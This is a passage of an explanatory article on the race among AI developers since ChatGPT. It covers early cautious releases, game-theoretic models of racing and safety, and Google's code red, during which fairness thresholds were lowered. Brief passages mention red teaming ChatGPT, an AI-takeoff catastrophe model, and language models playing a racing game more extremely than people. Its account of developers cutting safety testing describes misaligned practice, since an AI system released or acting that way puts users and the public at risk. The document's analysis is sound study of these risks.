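# The race between AI developers since ChatGPT and its effects on everyday life

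## The AI companies before ChatGPT, and what is meant by a race

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and compete hard to release it to the public. The best known are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Elon Musk's xAI. They are AI developers, meaning companies that train their own large AI models. People usually call their rivalry a race and date it from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Critics say the race has led developers to release products too early and neglect safety, and that ordinary people are harmed as a result at school, at work and in their private lives. Others, including OpenAI, say that releasing a system to the public is the only way to find out what harm it does.

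Google had a working chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT but did not release it to the public. This earlier period matters because saying that companies became hasty implies that they used to be slower or more careful.

### From training to release

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue and answer text. The Conversation described the learning as a repeated word-guessing game. When a guess is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the program, and after enough guesses the program can produce new, fluent text. A chatbot is a product that lets people talk to a language model. Its developer adds a chat window, filters against harmful requests and answers, and often access to the web. Generative AI is the wider term for software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request.

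The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers turn raw text into a product. They first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model then learns by repeatedly guessing the next word, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for the ones they prefer. They alternate this refinement with tests until the model does what they want. Before release, safety testing checks for harmful, false or dangerous behaviour, including through deliberate attempts to provoke it. After release, developers watch how people use the product and correct what goes wrong.

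These stages overlap, but much of the safety testing can't begin until the model is nearly finished. By then the developer has spent most of the money (a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch), and a rival may be about to launch. The final checks are therefore an obvious place for a company to save time.

Developers can also release a model to different degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access. The most closed developers share nothing. Others release a model in stages, let people use it on the developer's own servers, let other companies connect their software to it, or offer it for download. The most open publish everything, including the training data. More openness makes it easier for outsiders to find faults but harder for the developer to prevent misuse, and a model can't be recalled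 once people have downloaded it.

### The cautious years, 2016 to 2022

People in the industry kept retelling the story of Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 to talk with users and learn from them. Trolls fed it abuse, and within a day it was praising Hitler and calling for a race war, so Microsoft took it down. Two days after the launch, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

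OpenAI took a different approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. According to the company's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), GPT-2 had four versions with different numbers of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths inside a model. OpenAI released the smallest, with 124 million, in February and held back the others for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the aim was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

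During the delay, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to GPT-2 to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text, and monitored online forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but almost no sign of anyone doing it, though Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could see little of what governments and skilled criminals were doing. The episode also showed how little one company can achieve by holding back a model on its own. Students at two universities independently rebuilt GPT-2. One of them decided against publishing after talking to other researchers, but another group published its copy, partly to prove that it could be done.

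Google's case matters most for what came later. In January 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) presented Meena, a chatbot that Google had trained on 341 gigabytes of public social media conversations. Human raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena scored 79% on the combined measure, against 86% for people. Google offered no public demonstration, and Adiwardana and Luong gave safety and bias as the reasons.

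According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the Meena team at Google asked for at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness. The team enlarged the system and renamed it LaMDA, but Google still would not offer it as a public demo. Two of LaMDA's main builders, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character. In August 2022 Google let some users try LaMDA, but only in a set of structured scenarios.

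In November 2022 Meta published a demonstration of Galactica, a language model whose training data included 48 million scientific papers, and advertised it as able to summarise research and write scientific code. Scientists quickly showed that it produced plausible falsehoods, some of them offensive, and Meta removed the demonstration on 17 November, after three days. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, later told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project that the public had mistaken for a product, and that Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect of it. ChatGPT appeared two weeks after Meta removed the demonstration, and became popular even though it also made things up.

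This record is limited evidence that the companies were cautious. OpenAI and Google held models back before release, but Microsoft and Meta released theirs and withdrew them when people got angry, which shows weaker caution.

### What held the large firms back

Google put its reputation ahead of releasing a chatbot quickly. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company was losing its lead. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, answered that a small start-up has little to lose, whereas a chatbot that talked nonsense under Google's name could make people doubt its search results too.

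Google's parent company took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from advertising on those search results. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, which draws on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta, explains that a single answer has much less room for advertisements than a page of links. Google might also be liable for an answer in its own voice that was harmful or copied from someone else.

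Internal review slowed the companies further. Google had adopted its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Before publishing their work, Meta staff had to answer questions about how outsiders might misread it, and public relations staff reviewed some projects. Google said that a research prototype is far from a product that people can safely use every day. That seems true, but this view also suited Google because its existing business was doing very well.

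Employees complained about this for opposite reasons. Many engineers thought fear of bad publicity was burying good technology, while specialists in AI ethics thought they had no real power. The best known of these specialists, Timnit Gebru, helped lead Google's ethics team until late 2020. She later said of her standing in the company, "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." Gebru says Google fired her because she refused to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models and then complained about it in an email. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", warned that developers were training models on collections of text too large for anyone to check for bias (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Google says it did not fire her and that the paper lacked rigour.

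Gebru's explanation for Google's slowness is that the company had no strong business reason to risk its reputation. If she is right, the caution of these years depended on the absence of a serious competitor and would end when one arrived. The figures on releases are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Solaiman found that developers, especially large companies, became more likely to keep their language models closed after GPT-2, and that Google and its sister company DeepMind were the most closed. More powerful models may need more care, but keeping a model closed also protects trade secrets from rivals, so secrecy is poor evidence of concern for the public.

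### Race and arms race

A race here means a rivalry in which each developer expects to lose something by releasing or advancing later than the others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the first company to market can tie customers to its product and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. An early chatbot has a further advantage, because each user's reactions help to improve it. Shazeer said that when Character first used such feedback, engagement rose by more than 30%.

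However, being first does not guarantee success. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work which finds that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. In February 2023, Pichai reminded Google's staff that some of the company's most successful products had not been first. The race may also be what Askell and colleagues call "perpetual", with companies trying to stay ahead of one another but no finishing line. It is a race because of what the managers believe they will lose if they fall behind, and they can be wrong about that.

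"Arms race" is a stronger phrase, and it comes from the rivalry between states. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and China set itself the goal of leading by 2030. The phrase partly fits competition between states, where one state's gain in power can threaten another's survival. It fits military uses of AI best, though even that is disputed. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) denies that an AI arms race exists but accepts that military competition in AI is dangerous.

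Companies compete for users, money and staff. A company that comes second can still make a fortune, its customers can leave or sue, and the public often gets better and cheaper products. The philosopher Patrick Lin distinguished this from an arms race when he told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, "Competition is good, and an arms race is bad." The two are connected, since a government that fears falling behind another country has a reason to be lenient with its own companies. But a chatbot launch is a commercial event, so commercial explanations should be considered before military ones.

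In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) also object to the language of a race. They separate the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one, and argue that both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. Talk alone might do this because a manager who is convinced that rivals are skipping tests has a reason to skip them too, even if the rivals are testing carefully. Scharre has the same worry about armies. I know of no simple way to measure the effect of such language, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh grant that it reflects real changes in how companies and governments behave.

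### Three links

The complaint against the race contains three separate claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

1. Competition made developers release their products sooner. Launch dates and internal decisions bear on this.
2. Competition made developers do less safety work than they would otherwise have done. Here the evidence is staff, computing power, money and testing time.
3. The release of these products has changed people's lives, for better or worse. Only studies of the people themselves can settle that.

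Proving the first claim does not prove the second. Safety work takes time and money, so a company in a hurry is tempted to do less of it, and researchers use formal models of racing to try to predict when it will. But a company can also go faster by dropping other projects or reassigning staff, and reputation, lawsuits and regulation all give it reasons to keep testing. Microsoft even credits its safety work with making it faster. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) reports comments by Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer. He said that the Tay disaster had pushed Microsoft to take AI safety and ethics seriously, and that this preparation reduced internal resistance to adding OpenAI's technology to Bing. Scott was speaking in the week of the launch and had an interest in saying so, but his account is not absurd.

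Companies can also cut safety work for reasons unrelated to a race. Musk disbanded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, when Twitter was not rushing to release a chatbot. Technology shares were falling that winter, and large firms were laying off thousands of people. Companies that cut safety teams in those months might have been responding to competition or simply saving money, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

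It is also uncertain whether less safety work leads to more harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will behave in the world. A developer may therefore skip a test that would have found nothing, or run every test it has and still miss a fault that hurts someone. Nor does a lack of harm prove that caution worked. OpenAI was careful with GPT-2 and saw little misuse, but the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

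Some effects also come from products that work as intended. For example, more safety testing would probably not have stopped a chatbot from writing a pupil's essay on request. To blame the race for that essay, one would have to show that a later release would have given schools time to prepare, and that schools would have used that time.

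## Why competition might reduce safety: models and experiments

Nine years before ChatGPT appeared, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) predicted that competition would make AI developers less careful. They used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Their paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, describes several teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI, each able to go faster by taking fewer precautions. The central result needs only school algebra. A journal published the paper in 2016, and modellers still build on it.

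### The original model

Each team has a capability, a number for its skill at building AI. It chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

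A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and one of them leads by 0.3. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the other team overtake it. Call the leader's safety *s*. To win, the follower has to set its own safety just below *s* − 0.3, and winning is then worth about *s* − 0.3 to it, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − enmity). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

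*s* × (1 − enmity) ≥ *s* − lead, which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead ÷ enmity.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the safety level is 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5, but only 0.3 at an enmity of 1. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%, although only the teams' dislike of losing has changed, not their ability. Two equally capable teams would take no precautions at all, even if both were highly capable.

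Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is set at random between 0 and 1. At maximum enmity, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team risk to 42%.

Their most surprising result is that the 67% falls to 50% if neither of the two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that sees a rival close behind has a definite reason to cut precautions, but a team without that information might be risking a disaster in a race it would have won anyway. Adding more teams usually increases the danger too, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many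 rivals.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, some of which are strong. The model assumes that safety precautions slow developers down, so it can't be used to test whether they do in practice. It also assumes a single finishing line and a single prize. It leaves out sales, lawsuits and customers switching to competitors, all of which occur in the chatbot business.

### When competition rewards safety

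Drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that companies in older industries have to pay for their failures. Buyers who can recognize a dangerous product will pay less for it or buy from a competitor. Courts make companies compensate the people they hurt, and regulators can fine them. A company that expects to stay in business for decades also has a reputation to protect. Where these pressures are strong, a company can win customers by being safer, and competition improves safety.

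Askell and colleagues expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a language model, and even its developer can't reliably measure its risks. Many harms fall on people who never bought the product, or are spread so thinly across society that no court could attribute them to one company. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they would need, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another. This assessment dates from 2019, and laws can change these conditions.

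Trust between companies matters as well. In an invented example, two companies each earn 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Each company therefore earns more by being careless, whatever the other does, so both are careless and each earns 1, though both would have preferred 3.

Now suppose that customers can tell which companies are careless and will leave them for a careful rival if there is one, which cuts a careless company's payoff against a careful rival from 4 to 2. Being careful is then the better choice against a careful rival (3 rather than 2) but still the worse choice against a careless one (0 rather than 1), so a company should be careful if it thinks its rival will probably be careful too. If courts also charge every careless company 2 for the harm it does, being careful is better in both cases, and companies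 no longer need to trust each other.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a more elaborate version of the same problem. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If either firm gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the danger is moderate, each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so racing and holding back are both stable. This lends some support to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that talk of a race can help cause one.

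Companies can try to build such trust by policing themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, the nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme higher, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties.

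Some newer models include ordinary commerce. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms pay a provider for access to a language model, their safety-related costs can vary with how much they produce, and both they and the provider choose how much to invest in safety. This resembles the chatbot business more closely than a one-time race does. I think it is also a better starting point for studying everyday harms, because a company usually stays in business after causing them and still has to deal with its customers.

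### Releasing too soon

Competition can also lead companies to release products earlier, even if none of them cuts its safety budget. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, models two companies whose products become better and safer the longer they work on them. A company with no rival releases its product when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay in income. When two companies compete, the first to release takes the larger share of the market, so each wants to release just before the other. They keep choosing earlier dates until releasing a poor product first is worth no more than releasing a good one second.

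The effect can be large. Suppose a year's work closes about 63% of the remaining gap to a perfect product, and income loses about 10% of its value for each year of delay. By Qi's formulas, a company with no competitor would wait 2.4 years before releasing its product. With two companies, if the first to release gets 60% of the market, both would release in less than nine months.

Qi also found that a compulsory waiting period can backfire, because companies would declare an unfinished product complete to start the wait and then could not improve it until the wait ended. A minimum standard of quality avoids this problem, if a regulator can define one. The model's weak point is its assumption that more time always means more safety. A developer could spend the extra months making its product more powerful but no safer.

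### Testing the idea on people

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) calculated in *To regulate or not* how risky carelessness must be before companies avoid it. In their model, a careless company develops 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. If both companies are careless, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast, but their chance of keeping it is 1 minus the risk of a setback. Both would therefore do better by being careful once that risk exceeds one third.

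But each company is also tempted to beat a careful rival by being careless, so in a short race with a large prize, careful behaviour takes over only when the risk exceeds 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though everyone would be better off without it. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, careful behaviour can take over even at a risk of 60%.

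In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this into an online game. They recruited people through a website for paid research and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player represented a company in a "technological race" against one other player. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

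Unsafe moves also earned more in every round. If both players moved safely, they earned 1 unit each, and if both moved unsafely, they earned 2 each. If only one moved unsafely, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

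The game strongly rewards being slightly less careful than a rival. In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum, two players who always play safe earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 units. But if both always play unsafe, each can expect only about 7.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both failed. The first, implied by the earlier model, was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But from the second round on, players in both groups made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The second was that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, would predict unsafe moves, but it did not.

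After these results contradicted the model, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which played unsafe 64% of the time. A simple comparison suggests that this difference was real. But the new group also contained a much larger share of South Africans than the 60% group, and in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were too uncertain to show whether they were real.

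The result in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds of a player making an unsafe move were about twice as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

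The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind were more likely to play unsafe next, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to make another.

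A larger difficulty is that every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so the experiment can't show that people take fewer precautions when they compete than when they work alone. Strangers playing for a few pounds may also behave differently from a company's board. The choice of players seems to matter, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same game followed more extreme policies than people did.

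### How much faster does a race go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the size of the effect. Its model covers a future "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, which reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all the developers.

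The calculation turns on how much a month's delay must reduce the risk before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule that maximises the developers' joint profits, a cut of 0.25 percentage points in the accumulated risk is enough to make up for getting paid a month later. Each of three racing developers demands about 8.3 points, made up as follows:

- 0.25 points for getting paid later, as before
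- 0.5 points because each developer counts only its own third of the danger it adds
- 7.5 points because delay gives rivals a better chance of winning the market

Gan's main results follow from this difference.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
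| Common rule for all developers | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, and adjusted the strength of competition in the model to make that their best choice. The model estimates how much longer the same progress would take under a common rule, if all the other assumptions hold, but it offers no evidence that a race would take 18 months.

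Gan's estimate of how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first removes 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. If each developer first has to count all the danger its own research adds, removing the contest removes only 39% of it. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so no single percentage is the true one. The average is 65%, but it falls to 44% when Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

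The model fails for some ordinary inputs. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes spending half the computing power a stable choice. Gan cites takeoff forecasts with medians from 9 to 18 months, so the shorter ones fall in the range where the model fails. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although these don't assume a takeoff at full speed and so may understate the relevant risk. With a short takeoff and the original strength of contest, the developers in the model race even faster, so the failure doesn't mean that the race would stop.

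Gan also held safety research at 5% of computing power, so the main comparison tests the effect of speed, not safety investment. When Gan raised the safety share to 25% for everyone, the racing developers raised their capability share from 50% to 75%. Risk still fell, from 75% to 54%. In this model, safety work helps during a race, but developers offset part of the benefit by going faster. For a similar reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to slow the race.

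### Restraint and the number of competitors

In Gan's model of three developers, one developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their spending on capability only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule. A company that says it can't make the race safe on its own may therefore be right, though it has an interest in saying so.

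Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers found that rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits itself to caution, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Whether rivals do slow down may depend on the value of the prize. In Gan's model with three developers, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what a developer has at stake whether it wins or not, and by speeding up if it is worth less.

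The two models largely agree on how the number of competitors affects safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift them from safety to speed. Beyond a certain threshold number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer below the threshold, because the firm has enough for both speed and precautions, but more dangerous above it.

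This doesn't make monopoly the answer for AI in general, because these models assume that the first to arrive gains an enormous prize and that a failure can ruin everyone. Selling chatbots is ordinarily very different. Gan also describes a way to keep several developers and remove the race. If they all published their technical findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because they studied what happens when developers know how far ahead a rival is, not when they have everything the rival has.

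### Applying the models to real companies

These models are most useful for explaining why decent people might cut corners on something so dangerous. Managers may race even if they would all prefer to go slower, because none of them trusts the others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that this is one reason companies might sincerely ask for regulation while they race. They might also want rules that are harder on their smaller competitors, and the model can't distinguish between these motives.

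The models don't show how much safety work any company has cut, because neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Gan nor Qi measured a company's safety spending. Different inputs would also have changed their numbers. They all conclude that racing is dangerous, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all assume a large reward for speed.

These studies do, however, suggest what to look for. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, a leading company is likely to do less safety work when a rival catches up and more when it pulls ahead again. If Qi is right, companies are likely to bring launches forward when they expect a rival to launch. If companies are simply saving money, they are likely to cut safety teams when revenue or share prices fall, whatever their rivals are doing.

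## ChatGPT, Bing and Bard: the releases of November 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to some users on 21 March. Reporters later saw internal emails, slides and a recording from Google and Microsoft, so it is possible to compare what the companies told the public with what managers told their staff.

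### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT early

OpenAI spent most of 2022 preparing GPT-4, a much more capable language model than its earlier ones. It planned to launch GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November, an executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, using an older model, GPT-3.5. They did so in 13 days. Kevin Roose of The New York Times gave this account in a column that Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* on a university blog. People with inside knowledge of the company told Roose that some executives feared a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and thought that people's reactions to the old model would help them improve the new one.

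OpenAI's staff emphasise the second reason. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), researchers Christina Kim and Liam Fedus recalled that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least something more polished, after watching other companies' chatbots fail. John Schulman, a co-founder, decided against waiting. He and the chief executive, Sam Altman, believed it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

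Both accounts can be true. But Kim and Fedus still worked for OpenAI when they spoke, and wanting feedback sounds better than fearing a competitor, so the anonymous account deserves some weight. If it is right, OpenAI brought its launch forward because it expected a rival to launch, much as Qi's model predicts.

The hurry left little time for testing. Kim told The Verge that most of the system existed by mid-November but that nobody had tested it for security weaknesses. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the two weeks on red teaming, trying to make the system misbehave to find its faults.

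*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) gives the staff's reasons for thinking this was enough. Programmers at other companies had already been using GPT-3.5 for months, and it gave the same kinds of bad answers as ChatGPT. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team therefore didn't think of ChatGPT as "a completely new risk". Schulman said "limited evaluations" had shown it to be a bit more factual and safer than other models.

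This argument is incomplete because risk also depends on who uses a model. A programmer building a product on GPT-3.5 probably knew that it made things up, while a teenager doing homework might not have. Agarwal herself said that ChatGPT's popularity had made many known problems critical.

Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making AI do what its users want, told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI" had tried to break the model, and that outside groups had too. He can't have meant "everybody" literally, because many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice that the company had launched ChatGPT, according to a report that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog.

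In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "research preview" and warned of faults including plausible but wrong answers, bias and occasional compliance with harmful requests. It asked users to report problems and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for the best feedback. It also described the launch as a step in "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing models early and in stages to learn from real use.

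The word "preview" fit the small audience that OpenAI's employees expected. In an internal poll, most guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, but it had a million within five days.

### Thirty million users or a hundred million

The most famous figure for ChatGPT's growth, 100 million users in January 2023, is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, not a figure from OpenAI. The analysts used data from Similarweb, a company that measures website traffic, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). They also estimated that about 13 million different people visited the site each day that month. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gives a higher UBS figure of 123 million monthly visitors.

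Two people who knew the company's own numbers told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day, much lower than Similarweb's estimates. The gap is larger than it looks, because one person can make several visits in a day. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers the insiders' figure much more reliable, since Similarweb relies partly on data from browser extensions, small programs that only some people install.

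Even 30 million was extraordinary, since Instagram had needed almost a year to reach 10 million. But which number was right may have mattered little to the race, because Google's managers had reacted before either was published.

ChatGPT's success also suggested to competitors that caution had lost them users. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months earlier, and it attracted little interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said it was boring "because it was made safe", for example by changing the subject when a user mentioned religion. ChatGPT would discuss religion, and Roose reported that OpenAI had deliberately given it more freedom on such subjects than its earlier image generator, DALL-E 2. LeCun was defending his own company's unsuccessful product, and "safe" was a generous description because BlenderBot had still made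 racist remarks. But a manager who believed him would have had a commercial reason to loosen the rules.

### Google's code red

In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times, based on a memo and an audio recording, that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with abuse of its products) and other departments to help build and release AI products. The assignment was to last until a conference planned for May.

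The change took nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). On a Friday shortly before Christmas, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, called in four employees. They had spent weeks preparing a product safety meeting for the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who helped decide whether risky technology could go ahead. Walker told them the agenda had changed and they would have to make new slides over the weekend.

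Walker's remarks to the council are known second-hand from Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group that checked products against Google's AI principles. She attended the meeting and described it to her staff, and The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* draws on a recording of her account. She quoted Walker as saying, "This is the company priority", and then, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." He told the executives to speed up AI projects, and some replied that they would maintain safety standards. In the same month, Pichai and Jeff Dean were telling worried employees that Google had to be more careful than a start-up.

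Gennai then called a meeting of her group and said that products could now launch with lower scores on some of Google's measures of readiness, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Child safety still needed 100%. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough instead of 99%. This is unusually direct evidence of a manager lowering a specific safety standard to release products faster, though it doesn't show how much more biased a product with a score of 80 would be.

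By January the new approach had reached a slide presentation, which The New York Times reported on the 20th. Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products during 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to the extract in *ChatGPT, an OpenAI product could be the first real threat in decades* (2023). The Khaleej Times reprint describes how Google meant to get them out:

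- A "Green Lane" would push the employees who checked AI for fairness and ethics to approve it more quickly.
- Teams developing AI would find ways to review their own work.
- Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing the technology.

In a plan to approve products faster, "recalibrate" probably meant accepting more risk. The fast lane alone is weaker evidence of carelessness, because some of the old delay was bureaucratic. One former employee told Bloomberg that Google's engineers had found it so hard to get access to the company's best models that they often tried out ideas on other companies' models first. Gaurav Nemade, who had managed Google's early chatbot work, saw "some positive changes" in the code red. Letting teams review themselves is harder to excuse, because they have the strongest desire to launch.

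In its antitrust case against Google, the US government later attributed the code red to Microsoft's widely publicised deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing, as Fortune (2023) reported from the trial. The dates fit ChatGPT's release better, because Grant and Metz reported the code red in December, before Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January. But in both explanations competition caused the change, and Microsoft's plans may well have kept up the pressure.

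### Bard on Monday, Bing on Tuesday

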